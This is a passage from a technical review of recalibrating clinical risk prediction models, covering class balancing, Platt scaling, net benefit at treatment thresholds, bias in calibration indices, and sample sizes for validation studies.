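Platt scaling brought the ECE of the SMOTE models well below that of the models trained on the original data. But Liu did not recalibrate the latter, so we can't tell from the table whether SMOTE contributed anything. Gradient boosting was overconfident even without balancing, with an ECE of 0.082 against 0.023 for the random forest, and Platt scaling would probably have reduced that error too. SMOTE raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but the gain disappeared after recalibration.

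Holding out 30% of the training data explains part of the loss in AUC, and Liu attributes the rest to the calibration map and SMOTE. Here the map can change how patients from different folds rank against each other, because Liu fitted a separate sigmoid in each of the five folds and pooled the predictions before computing the AUC.

Liu also tried to correct the SMOTE models with the formula for a known shift in the event rate. For gradient boosting, the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on the income data it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. The intercepts in the clinical data sets suggest that the formula overcorrected because SMOTE had shifted the trees' predictions by much less than the formula corrects for. The income data contained many yes-or-no columns, such as marital status. SMOTE's interpolation gives these columns fractional values that no real person has, and a tree can use them to recognise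 artificial cases.

Undersampling worsened calibration the most. On the yeast data, with 70 non-events for every event, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample is also undersampled, so the comparison cannot show whether the small training set or the change in event rate raised the ECE. The change in event rate is enough to account for the result. An ECE of 0.395 at an event rate of 1.4% implies an average prediction of about 41%, which the shift formula converts to 1%.

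Liu concludes that recalibration repairs undersampled models as well, but tested it only on SMOTE models.

### Reconciling the two findings

*The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion. In simulations with several machine-learning algorithms, balancing the classes led to overestimated risks that recalibration could not always correct. Both findings can be right, because recalibration can remove only some of the harm that balancing does.

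Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed that refitting the intercept removes a shift in the log-odds. Fitting a sigmoid on held-out patients also corrects the slope. Neither method can remove a curved distortion, which SMOTE can produce in tree models.

Recalibration cannot restore a model's lost ability to rank patients by risk. Undersampling discards patients, which leaves the model less data to learn from. In Andersen and colleagues' study, SMOTE reduced the AUC of AutoGluon, a program that combines several kinds of model, from 0.84 to 0.73 for undiagnosed diabetes and left it with a calibration slope of 0.17. A sigmoid could bring the slope back to 1, but the model would still distinguish patients much less well than the one trained on the original data.

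Sigmoid calibration also needs enough cases in the rarer class. Four of Liu's five data sets had between 268 and 1,915, enough to fit a usable sigmoid. A simulated training set of 2,500 patients with a 1% event rate has only about 25 events to split between training and calibration, so both the model and its correction are unreliable.

Some calibration measures can also miss problems that recalibration fails to fix. The yeast data set had only 34 events, which leaves about 8 for each calibration set, yet Platt scaling still gave an ECE of 0.004. A constant prediction of 1.4% would do about as well. Carriero and colleagues were concerned with reliable risk estimates for individual patients, which is a stricter test.

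A developer who wants calibrated risks therefore has little reason to balance the training data. If someone else has already trained the model on balanced data, fitting a sigmoid on unbalanced held-out patients is likely to remove most of the overestimation. The AUC on the same patients shows whether the model has also become worse at ranking them by risk.

### Small test sets and uncertain outcomes

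Few of these clinical studies could measure calibration precisely. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a reliable calibration curve. The asthma study easily met this minimum, but the vancomycin study had only 172 and 87, and the glioblastoma study had 32 and 13.

*Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study from Vietnam, had only 13 deaths in its test set. After strong balancing, all its models overestimated risk, with calibration intercepts from -1.00 to -1.91. The best Brier score was 0.085, slightly worse than the 0.083 from predicting the 9.1% event rate for everyone. With so few deaths, the 95% interval for the event rate runs from about 5% to 15%.

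Real patients' true risks are unknown, and sometimes their outcomes are too. In the glioblastoma study, doctors had used biopsy or pathology to confirm only six of the 51 scans labelled as treatment effects, and had judged the others by scans and follow-up. If some of those patients had tumour, the sigmoid was fitted to the doctors' labels and not to the actual frequency of tumour. The asthma study relied on what families reported in a survey.

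The simulations don't have this problem, but they are simpler than real data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated independent, normally distributed predictors of equal strength, which is an easy case for logistic regression.

Selective reporting is harder to judge. Intharah and colleagues found that new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in papers by the variants' developers, but independent studies find that the gains shrink with strong classifiers and well-chosen thresholds. Intharah and colleagues also estimate, from a random sample of 300 applications, that 37% balanced the whole data set before splitting it. This puts copies of test patients, or artificial cases interpolated from them, in the training data, which makes the test results look better than they should.

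The clinical reports leave similar room for choice in the analysis. Sun and colleagues prepared no protocol and added the Platt scaling analysis at the request of reviewers. They had planned to recalibrate their logistic regression only if its calibration slope fell outside 0.90 to 1.10, but they did not set that range before seeing the results. The slope was 0.91. They disclose all of this, but if a team tried several corrections on a small test set and published only the best one, readers would not know about the others.

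## Decision analysis: how recalibration changes who is treated

Several clinical studies report better Brier scores after Platt scaling, but the improvement helps patients only if it changes their treatment or what doctors tell them. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so a clinic that gives its ten places to the patients with the highest predicted risk would choose the same ten before and after recalibration.

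Burlea, Buzea and colleagues (2026), in *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, predicted missed appointments at a dental clinic in Riyadh and assumed that staff had time to contact the patients for only 10% of appointments. On 31,426 later appointments, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.147 to 0.057. Scaling would not have changed a ranking by probability alone, but it can change the ranking that Burlea and colleagues preferred, which multiplies the probability by the appointment's length. Even so, the chosen appointments covered almost the same share of all missed minutes, 22.83% with the raw probabilities and 23.04% with the scaled ones.

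The size of a predicted risk matters when a doctor compares it with a fixed threshold, such as a guideline's cut-off for prescribing statins, or tells a patient the number. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation. An estimate that is far too high gives them false hope, and one that is far too low can lead a couple with good prospects into treatment with side effects they could have avoided. The size also matters when somebody compares or combines risks from different models, because 20% from one model may mean the same as 12% from another.

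### The risk threshold and net benefit

Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and a harm C to a patient who would not. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from treatment is p × B - (1 - p) × C. This is positive when the odds of the event, p / (1 - p), are greater than C / B. The risk threshold t is the risk at which benefit and harm balance:

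t / (1 - t) = C / B

A treatment threshold of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which implies that treating a patient needlessly does a quarter as much harm as treating a patient with the event does good. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, express this as a doctor might: "I would not do more than five biopsies to find one cancer". American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins above a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, point out that this threshold implies that treatment benefits a person who would have the event about 12 times as much as it harms a person who would not.

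Net benefit uses the same odds to combine both kinds of result in one number. If doctors treat everyone at or above the threshold, then

net benefit = TP / N - (FP / N) × t / (1 - t)

where TP is the number of treated patients who have the event, FP is the number of treated patients who do not, and N is the number of all patients. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. The net benefit of treating everyone is positive if the threshold is below the event rate and negative if it is above. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if it does better than both of these simple policies.

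### A worked example at a 10% threshold

A treatment threshold of 10% implies that the harm of treating a patient who would not have the event is one ninth of the benefit of treating one who would. If a model overstates patients' risks, recalibration lowers its predictions, and fewer patients reach the threshold.

| Policy | Patients treated | With the event | Without the event | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
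| Model before recalibration | 400 | 80 | 320 | 0.044 |
| Model after recalibration | 250 | 70 | 180 | 0.050 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration moves 150 patients below the 10% treatment threshold. Ten of them will have the event, a rate of 6.7%, so at this threshold treating them does more harm than good. Leaving those ten untreated loses 10 units of net benefit, and sparing the other 140 gains 140/9 = 15.6 units. The net gain of 5.6 per 1,000 patients is equivalent to finding five or six more patients with the event at no extra harm. At a threshold of 5%, however, these 150 patients would be worth treating.

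Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives two checks. A model does better than treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the other patients is below the threshold. The uncalibrated model in the example passes both checks, with event rates of 20% and 3.3%, although it leads doctors to treat 150 too many patients. Beating both policies therefore doesn't show that a model is well calibrated.

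A hospital could get the same treatment decisions as recalibration by moving the cut-off instead. If a model doubles every patient's odds, treating patients above a displayed risk of 18% selects the same people as treating those above a corrected risk of 10%. Mishra and colleagues use this equivalence to show the most net benefit that any recalibration could gain. They keep the harm-to-benefit ratio fixed, calculate the net benefit at every possible cut-off on the original score, and find the highest value. But moving the cut-off leaves the displayed risks wrong, so doctors could not pass them on to patients.

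### Calibration at the threshold

Mishra and colleagues also prove that, among all recalibrated versions of a score, the one with the highest net benefit is calibrated at the treatment threshold. Errors that leave a prediction on the same side of the threshold do not change who is treated. If the threshold is 10%, a patient with a true risk of 40% is treated whether the model predicts 40% or 70%.

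A sigmoid fitted to all patients is not optimized for any particular treatment threshold. In the earlier example with true risks of 5%, 10% and 60%, the best-fitting sigmoid gave 2.4%, 15.3% and 57.4%. At a threshold of 12%, doctors who used these estimates would treat the middle group, whose true risk is only 10%. The net benefit would be 0.008 lower than if they treated only the highest-risk group.

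Mishra and colleagues propose two ways to fit the slope and intercept that account for the threshold. Weighted logistic recalibration gives more weight to patients whose risk is near the threshold. Constrained logistic recalibration limits the choice of slope and intercept to reach the highest possible net benefit. Both gave a higher estimated net benefit than existing methods when the team recalibrated the American cardiovascular risk score on part of a multi-ethnic cohort. Weighting uses less of the data and so makes the fitted parameters more variable, which is a problem for a small hospital with little data. Mishra and colleagues suggest trying either method only if ordinary recalibration leaves the net benefit more than one standard error below the peak.

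### When a model does worse than a simple policy

Van Calster and Vickers simulated models with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998 and event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, with 500,000 patients in each setting. They then distorted the correct risks by changing the calibration intercept or slope. Miscalibration lowered net benefit in every setting, and in some it made the model worse than treating everyone or no one.

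The table applies the net benefit formula to one of their settings, with an event rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.76. "Too high" and "too low" mean that the predicted odds are wrong by a factor of 2.7, corresponding to calibration intercepts of -1 and +1, respectively.

| Policy | Threshold 10% | Threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risks | 0.126 | 0.026 |
| Risks too high | 0.117 | -0.029 |
| Risks too low | 0.103 | 0.010 |
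| Treat everyone | 0.111 | -0.333 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

Overestimated risks do harm at the high threshold of 40%. Only 36% of the patients the model selects for treatment have the event, so treating no one would be better. Underestimated risks do harm at the low threshold. Of the patients the model leaves untreated, 11% have the event, so treating everyone would be better. Overconfident models can do harm in both ways because they underestimate low risks and overestimate high ones. In the simulations, underconfident models lost some net benefit but never did worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

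The damage was smaller when the model ranked patients well and when the threshold was close to the event rate. When the threshold equals the event rate, net benefit is the event rate × (sensitivity − false-positive rate), which is positive for any model that ranks patients better than chance. The threshold and event rate were both 10% in the worked example, so overestimation could reduce net benefit but not make it negative.

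Van Calster and Vickers also describe a real case. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may contain only benign tissue. A model trained on 150 Norwegian patients predicted the probability of benign tissue. In 315 patients from Indiana, its AUC was 0.77 and its calibration slope only 0.53, and it did worse than a simple policy at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. The high range probably matters more in practice, because a surgeon would want to be fairly sure that the tissue is benign before leaving it in place. After recalibration, the model no longer did worse than a simple policy at any threshold, but the correction used the calibration curve of the same 315 patients, so this result is probably too favourable.

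### QRISK2 and NICE Framingham

The two British cardiovascular models from the introduction had almost the same AUC, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while QRISK2-2011 selected 110. In the validation cohort, 8.7% of men and 6.6% of women had a cardiovascular event within ten years, so the threshold was far above the event rate, where overestimation does the most harm. Van Calster and Vickers report that NICE Framingham did worse than treating no one at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

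*Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* reports results for a cohort from west London. At the 20% threshold, a Framingham score classified 1,025 people as high risk, of whom 251 had an event, and QRISK2 classified 683, of whom 193 had an event. Weighting each false positive at a quarter of a true positive gives 251 - 774/4 = 57.5 for Framingham and 193 - 490/4 = 70.5 for QRISK2. (The paper's counts by sex add up to 1,005 for Framingham, which would give 62.5 and leave QRISK2 ahead.) Framingham classified 342 more people as high risk, but only 58 more who had an event, or 17% of the difference.

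Among African Caribbean participants, treating nobody would have had a higher net benefit than using either score. Nine of the 107 participants selected by Framingham (8%) and four of the 38 selected by QRISK2 (11%) had an event, and both rates are below the threshold. The numbers are small, but they illustrate why a sigmoid fitted to a whole population may not correct the risks in every group.

British guidelines have since lowered the threshold to 10%. According to *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, 99.0% of men aged 60 or over had a QRISK2 risk at or above that level, compared with 5.6% of men in their forties. A modest correction would change few decisions for the older men if most of them are far above the threshold.

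Calibration also affects how useful a new marker seems. Van Calster and Vickers simulated adding a marker that raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. If the model with the marker was miscalibrated, its net benefit could fall below that of the model without it. Conversely, the marker looks better than it is if the old model is applied unchanged while the new one is fitted to local patients. Recalibrating both models on the same patients would make the comparison fairer.

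Good calibration doesn't make a forecast informative, however. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two rain forecasts in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first always gives 50% and is perfectly calibrated. The second gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, it gives 49% when the true frequency is 51%, and 51% when the true frequency is 49%. The second forecast is slightly miscalibrated, but no decision-maker would do worse with it than with the first.

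### A typhoid study that rejected Platt scaling

Momahhed and Haghighathoseini (2026), in *Machine learning–optimized discharge timing in typhoid care*, used insurance claims from 13,105 typhoid episodes in Iran. They trained a boosted-tree model to identify patients whose hospital stay might be longer than necessary. If the predicted probability was 0.50 or higher, a doctor would review whether the patient could go home earlier. They checked the probabilities against the actual rate of reducible stays among the 5,784 patients who spent at least one day in hospital.

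| Measure | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 71.3% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Actual rate of reducible stays | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AUC | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.633 |
| Brier score | 0.453 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| ECE | 0.530 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| Patients eligible for earlier discharge | 1,055 | 0 | 34 |
| Projected bed-days freed | 1,801 | 0 | 88 |

Platt scaling corrected the average predicted risk but left no patient with a risk above 0.50, so the projected savings disappeared. Momahhed and Haghighathoseini called this clinically unacceptable and kept the uncalibrated probabilities.

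Their reasoning has some merit. The model only prompts a review, and a doctor still decides when the patient goes home, so a false alarm does little harm. They did not calculate savings from the raw probabilities, which they estimate would have inflated the result 3.9 times, and they published the calibration results in full. Applying Platt scaling while leaving the cut-off at 0.50 would indeed have made the tool useless.

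The problem, however, was the cut-off. A threshold of 0.50 implies that an unnecessary review does as much harm as a useful one does good. At that threshold, the uncalibrated list has a net benefit of -0.44, because 3,603 of its 4,658 patients had no reducible stay. The calibrated model selects no one, which is better because its net benefit is 0. But Momahhed and Haghighathoseini consider it acceptable that only 1 in 4.4 selected patients benefits, which fits a threshold of about 23% at most. At a threshold of 20%, the same list has a net benefit of 0.027, compared with -0.022 for reviewing everyone. Converting the old cut-off with the fitted sigmoid would have given almost exactly the same list, with probabilities that doctors could take literally.

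No calibrated risk came near 50% because the model's discrimination was weak. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, an AUC of 0.59 and an event rate of 18% would mean that a patient with a 50% risk had a score more than four standard deviations above the average for patients without a reducible stay, and hardly anyone scores that high. The Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.145, barely better than the 0.149 from predicting 18.2% for everyone.

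The model was weak here because it had learned to predict a different outcome. Its AUC was 0.862 on its original task, which the paper describes as predicting stays of three days or more. But the results count all 5,784 inpatients as prolonged stays and the 7,321 same-day cases as not prolonged, so the model learned to distinguish inpatients from same-day patients. A mean prediction of 71% is plausible for that task but gives little information about which inpatients could go home earlier.

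Even the AUC of 0.59 is probably too favourable. The study's formula counts a stay as reducible only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.50. Since 79.4% of inpatients stayed exactly one day, about 1,190 stayed longer, but only 1,055 count as reducible. The other 135 or so had lower predictions and count as correctly excluded, which explains the reported sensitivity of 100%. Including them, about 21% of all inpatients stayed longer than one day, compared with 23% of those on the list, so the list was little better than a random selection.

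A single sigmoid also could not suit both private and public hospitals. The uncalibrated predictions were 55 percentage points too high on average in private hospitals but 5 points too low in public ones, where 165 of 224 inpatients had a reducible stay. Platt scaling moved every prediction below 25%, which left the average predicted risk in public hospitals about 50 points too low. A separate sigmoid for public hospitals might have kept many of their patients' predictions above 50%. But among children and young adults, the model ranked patients worse than chance, and no recalibration with a positive slope can correct that.

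*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* shows the usual way to handle a rare outcome. It describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. The model was trained on oversampled data and predicted almost 20 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Refitting the intercept lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. After this, the model did better than the two simple policies at thresholds between 1% and 28%, a range that does not include 50%.

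### Evidence from actual decisions

None of these studies observed what doctors did with recalibrated risks. Van Calster and Vickers, Mishra and colleagues, and Burlea and colleagues all calculated the consequences of acting on the predictions, using simulated patients or past records. Momahhed and Haghighathoseini had no clinical notes, so nobody checked whether the patients on their list were well enough to leave hospital. Burlea and colleagues cite a randomised study in which phone calls guided by a prediction model modestly reduced missed appointments in primary care, but that study tested the calls, not the recalibration.

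A trial would have to be very large to detect an effect of recalibration on patients' health. In the worked example, suppose treatment prevents one event in five. Before recalibration, 84 of every 1,000 patients would still have the event, and afterwards 86 would. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The main gain is that 140 fewer patients per 1,000 receive treatment they do not need. If doctors followed the threshold, a trial with about 150 patients in each group could detect the fall in treatment from 40% to 25%.

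## Validation studies: checking calibration before the probabilities are used

Recalibration improves treatment decisions only if the corrected risks are accurate for the patients doctors will see, and this cannot be checked on the calibration set. There, the corrected risks have a calibration slope of 1 and a calibration intercept of 0 almost by construction. If a developer fits a sigmoid on 500 patients to a model that is already perfectly calibrated, the sigmoid fits chance variation in their outcomes. The average log loss then improves by about 0.002 on those patients but worsens by about the same amount on new ones.

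Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) say in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, that evaluation data should share no participants with the data used to train a model, tune its settings or choose between versions. A sigmoid is part of the model that doctors will use, so the evaluation data should also exclude the patients whose data were used to fit it.

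The faults a validation can find depend on where its test patients come from. Internal validation tests the model on patients from the population it was developed in, for example with a random split, and shows whether the sigmoid has the right shape and whether chance distorted its parameters. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting, and shows whether the intercept still holds for them. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration more important in external validation, because a model's average prediction normally matches the event rate in its own population.

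### Four checks in order

Van Calster and colleagues applied the usual checks to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. They computed confidence intervals by drawing 1,000 samples with replacement from these women and repeating the calculation on each sample.

| Check | Ideal | ADNEX (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events / expected events | 1 | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) |
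| Calibration intercept, slope held at 1 | 0 | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) |
| Smoothed calibration curve | On the diagonal | Almost entirely above it |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Above both simple policies | 0.44, against 0.43 for treating everyone |

Mean risk can be checked by comparing the observed number of events with the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX the expected number was about 353, an average prediction of 39%, but 49% of the women had cancer. A developer can check whether chance could explain such a gap. If the predicted risks for 1,000 patients add up to 100 and have an AUC of about 0.76, chance alone gives the number of events a standard deviation of about 9. Chance could plausibly explain 85 observed events, but 70 would point to a real fault.

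The interval for the ADNEX intercept is far from 0, and the interval for the slope includes 1. This suggests that the risks are too low by a roughly constant shift in log-odds, which refitting the intercept alone could correct. Without intervals, a developer can't distinguish a fault from noise. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* (Pazaras, Siargkas and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 160 women, about 23 of whom developed diabetes in pregnancy. The slope was 0.56 and the intercept -1.83. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.1 to 1. The paper advises against using the model for absolute risks. The test set was large enough to expose a gross error in the intercept, but it could hardly have confirmed that a better model was well calibrated.

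Because Platt scaling has already adjusted the slope and intercept, a smoothed calibration curve is the best test of whether a sigmoid was the right shape. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting this curve with confidence intervals. Plots of grouped patients depend on how the groups are chosen, and one group can contain patients with very different predictions. A curve that bends away from the diagonal calls for a more flexible correction, such as beta calibration, if there are enough events to fit it.

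**Net benefit.** At the 10% threshold, ADNEX selected 578 women for advanced surgery, of whom 414 had cancer. Of the 316 it did not select, 20 (6.3%) had cancer. Because that rate is below the threshold, using the model was better than giving every woman advanced surgery, even though it underestimated risk. But the miscalibration still affected decisions. Van Calster and colleagues found that, if a missed cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the best cut-off on the uncorrected predictions was 6%.

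Refitting the slope and intercept on the same 894 women improved the Brier score and log loss and did not reduce net benefit. But accuracy worsened markedly, as did the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of selected patients who have cancer. Recalibration raised the women's estimated risks, so more women crossed the 10% threshold, both with and without cancer. Accuracy gives an unnecessary operation the same weight as a missed cancer, which is inconsistent with a 10% threshold. A team that judged Platt scaling by accuracy at this threshold would have rejected it even though it improved the risk estimates.

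### Why the ICI is too high in small samples

Developers often compare the integrated calibration index (ICI) before and after recalibration. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) explains why the ICI makes models look worse calibrated than they are, especially when the test set is small.

At each predicted risk, the curve estimates a calibration error e, the observed frequency minus the prediction. The estimate varies from sample to sample, and its sign can vary too. If the true error is 0, the estimate is positive in half of samples and negative in the other half, and these errors cancel on average. The ICI takes absolute values first, so they can't cancel. In effect, the negative half of the distribution folds over onto the positive half. If the estimate is normally distributed around e with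 standard error σ, its absolute value follows a folded normal distribution, whose mean is

σ√(2/π) × exp(-e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) - 1]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When e = 0, this comes to about 0.8σ. The table applies the formula with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

| True error at this predicted risk | Average absolute error estimated |
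|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.4 points |
| 1 point | 2.5 points |
| 4.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 9 points | 9.0 points |

The bias is largest for well-calibrated models and almost disappears when the true error is several standard errors from 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) has the same problem.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrated this with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients (7.0%) died within 30 days. They trained one logistic regression on 8,830 patients and another on 500 of them. Keeping both models fixed, they computed the ICI on random samples from the other 32,000 patients, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The table gives the average ICI per thousand, so 10 means an average error of one percentage point.

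| Test patients | Model trained on 8,830: raw ICI | Corrected | Model trained on 500: raw ICI | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

The ICI of the model trained on the larger training set fell from 13.0 to 4.4 as the test sample grew, although the model did not change. With 500 test patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ICI of about 12.0 because of noise, so a result of 13.0 is little evidence of miscalibration.

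The bias also makes the benefit of recalibration look smaller. The worse model's ICI is 3.6 times the better model's when measured on 32,000 patients, but only 1.5 times when measured on 500. If Platt scaling made a model like the worse one as well calibrated as the better one, a developer with 500 test patients would see the ICI fall from about 19 to 13 and might conclude that most of the error remained.

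### A correction for the bias

The corrected figures in the table come from Sadatsafavi and colleagues' Global Inversion method. It assumes that the true error curve is the observed one scaled down by a factor k, between 0 and 1. For any k, the folded-normal formula gives the ICI that a study of this size would produce on average. The method finds the k that makes this average equal the observed ICI, then multiplies the observed ICI by that k. If the observed ICI is no larger than the noise level, the corrected value is 0. In an example with 248 people, the raw ICI was 55 per thousand and the noise level 43, which gave k = 0.68 and a corrected ICI of 38.

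The method needs only the calibration curve and its standard errors, which common smoothing software provides. An alternative is to estimate the bias at each point from the observed errors and subtract it, but this usually removes too little, because the observed errors are too large and the formula gives a smaller bias for larger errors.

In simulations, Global Inversion reduced the average ICI of perfectly calibrated models from 24.5 to 8.3 per thousand, so some bias remained. For miscalibrated models, the average bias fell from 8.7 to 2.4, but the typical error of a single estimate barely changed, from 12.7 to 12.4. With another smoothing method, the typical error rose from 10.9 to 12.0 because the correction sometimes removed too much. The correction therefore makes comparisons between samples of different sizes fairer, but estimates from small studies remain imprecise.

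The usual way to compute a confidence interval for the ICI is to resample the test patients and recompute the ICI each time. Every result is above 0, so the interval never includes 0, even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a developer applies the correction within each new sample, some results can be exactly 0, so the interval can include 0. Nobody has yet tested how often these corrected intervals contain the true value.

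### Checking subgroups

A single sigmoid can leave opposite errors in two subgroups, so validation has to examine subgroups separately. Van Calster and colleagues drew separate curves for women before and after menopause. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* that a cardiac surgery model that overestimates risk in one group can steer patients in that group away from operations that would help them.

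Folding bias makes these comparisons misleading because small groups have larger standard errors. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for two ethnic groups with 5,000 and 500 patients in the test set. If the outcome is about as common as death was in the heart attack trial, the smaller group would have an ICI of about 12 per thousand and the larger group about 4. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a real comparison in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was more than ten times smaller than the largest. Without a correction, a reader could mistake this effect of sample size for unfairness. A hospital that knows about the bias could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real miscalibration in a small group as noise.

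The observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration intercept suit small groups better because they keep the sign of the error, so sampling noise does not consistently push them up or down. With 500 patients and an event rate of 7%, the intercept has a standard error of about 0.18, which is small enough to detect a doubling of the odds but not a 20% change. A group's intercept can also be close to 0 when its low predicted risks are too low and its high ones too high. Developers should choose the subgroups before they see the results, because with 20 subgroups at least one will probably look miscalibrated by chance.

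### Tests of fit

Some validation studies report a test of fit, which gives a P value for the hypothesis that the predicted risks are correct. The most familiar, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compares observed with expected events in each. The Cox test checks whether the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. EDGE, a recent test by Ebrahim, compares the errors in the groups with a few typical shapes of miscalibration.

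Ebrahim compared these and other tests in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, using data with known true risks. When predictions were correct, most of the tests had a false alarm rate of about 5%, as intended. When predictions were off by one percentage point on average, EDGE detected the error in 40% of cases and Hosmer-Lemeshow in 35%. The gap between these two tests was widest, at 12 percentage points, when the average error was three percentage points. The Cox test performed almost exactly as well as EDGE. Four other tests detected miscalibration least often, including one that only compares the total numbers of observed and expected events. That test detected an average error of five percentage points in 66% of cases, compared with 98% for EDGE. Le Cessie and van Houwelingen's test, which also uses the patients' characteristics, detected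 the one-point error in 56% of cases.

Even the better tests therefore missed a one-percentage-point error about half the time or more. Such an error may be unimportant when 30% of patients have the event, but it is a third of the average risk when 3% do.

Ebrahim also tried a rule for deciding whether recalibration had worked. If the Cox test rejected the original predictions, the rule was to fit a sigmoid on 500 local patients, then raise a warning if EDGE rejected the corrected predictions. In 86% to 88% of the cases with a warning, the corrected risks were still off by more than 1.5 percentage points on average, or 0.45 points when the event rate was 3%. When the Cox test had rejected the original predictions but no warning followed, only 47% to 52% of the corrected models were adequate, so the absence of a warning gave little assurance that recalibration had worked. These percentages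 depend on how many models in the simulation were poor, so a hospital may see different figures.

In a large sample, a calibration test can find even a trivial error significant. In Ebrahim's real patient data, EDGE still rejected 37% to 100% of the recalibrated samples, although recalibration had removed most of the error caused by a change in event rate. These tests can also miss a serious error in a small study, and the P value does not show the size or direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test and warn that any calibration test can mislead. Ebrahim, however, recommends the Cox test or EDGE. Either can supplement the calibration curve, but the curve and its interval show whether the error is large enough to matter.

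### How many patients a validation needs

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the AUC and the calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point, because precision also depends on how spread out the predictions are. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that sample sizes based on simulation were more reliable than rules of thumb.

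Riley and colleagues calculate the sample size for a validation study from the expected event rate, AUC and distribution of predictions, and the desired width of each 95% interval. For a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of patients, an interval of width 0.1 for the AUC required 347 patients, and a reasonably precise observed-to-expected ratio required 423. An interval of width 0.3 for the calibration slope, such as 0.85 to 1.15, required 949 patients, 408 of them with the event. The study needs the largest of these sample sizes, 949. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* adds calculations for performance measures at a risk threshold, none of which required as many as 949 patients for the covid-19 model.

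Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 validation studies of each size for a perfectly calibrated version of the model, and plotted the 100 calibration curves for each size together. The table gives the typical vertical spread of the curves over most of the range of predictions.

| Patients | Events | Spread of the calibration curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
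| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

With only 100 patients, the calibration curve at predictions below 5% could lie anywhere from about 0 to 30%, even though the model was correct. Based on the last row, going from 949 to 2,137 patients appears to add little precision for the number of patients added.

For a rarer outcome, the slope calculation can give a sample size close to the old rule's. The earlier hypothetical model that predicts either 5% or 30% needs about 1,950 test patients for the same precision in the slope, and about 195 of them would have the event. At an event rate of 1%, 200 events would take 20,000 patients. A hospital that can't get that many patients can still estimate the intercept and slope without drawing a full curve. Van Calster and colleagues defended this in 2019 as a reasonable minimum for small data sets.

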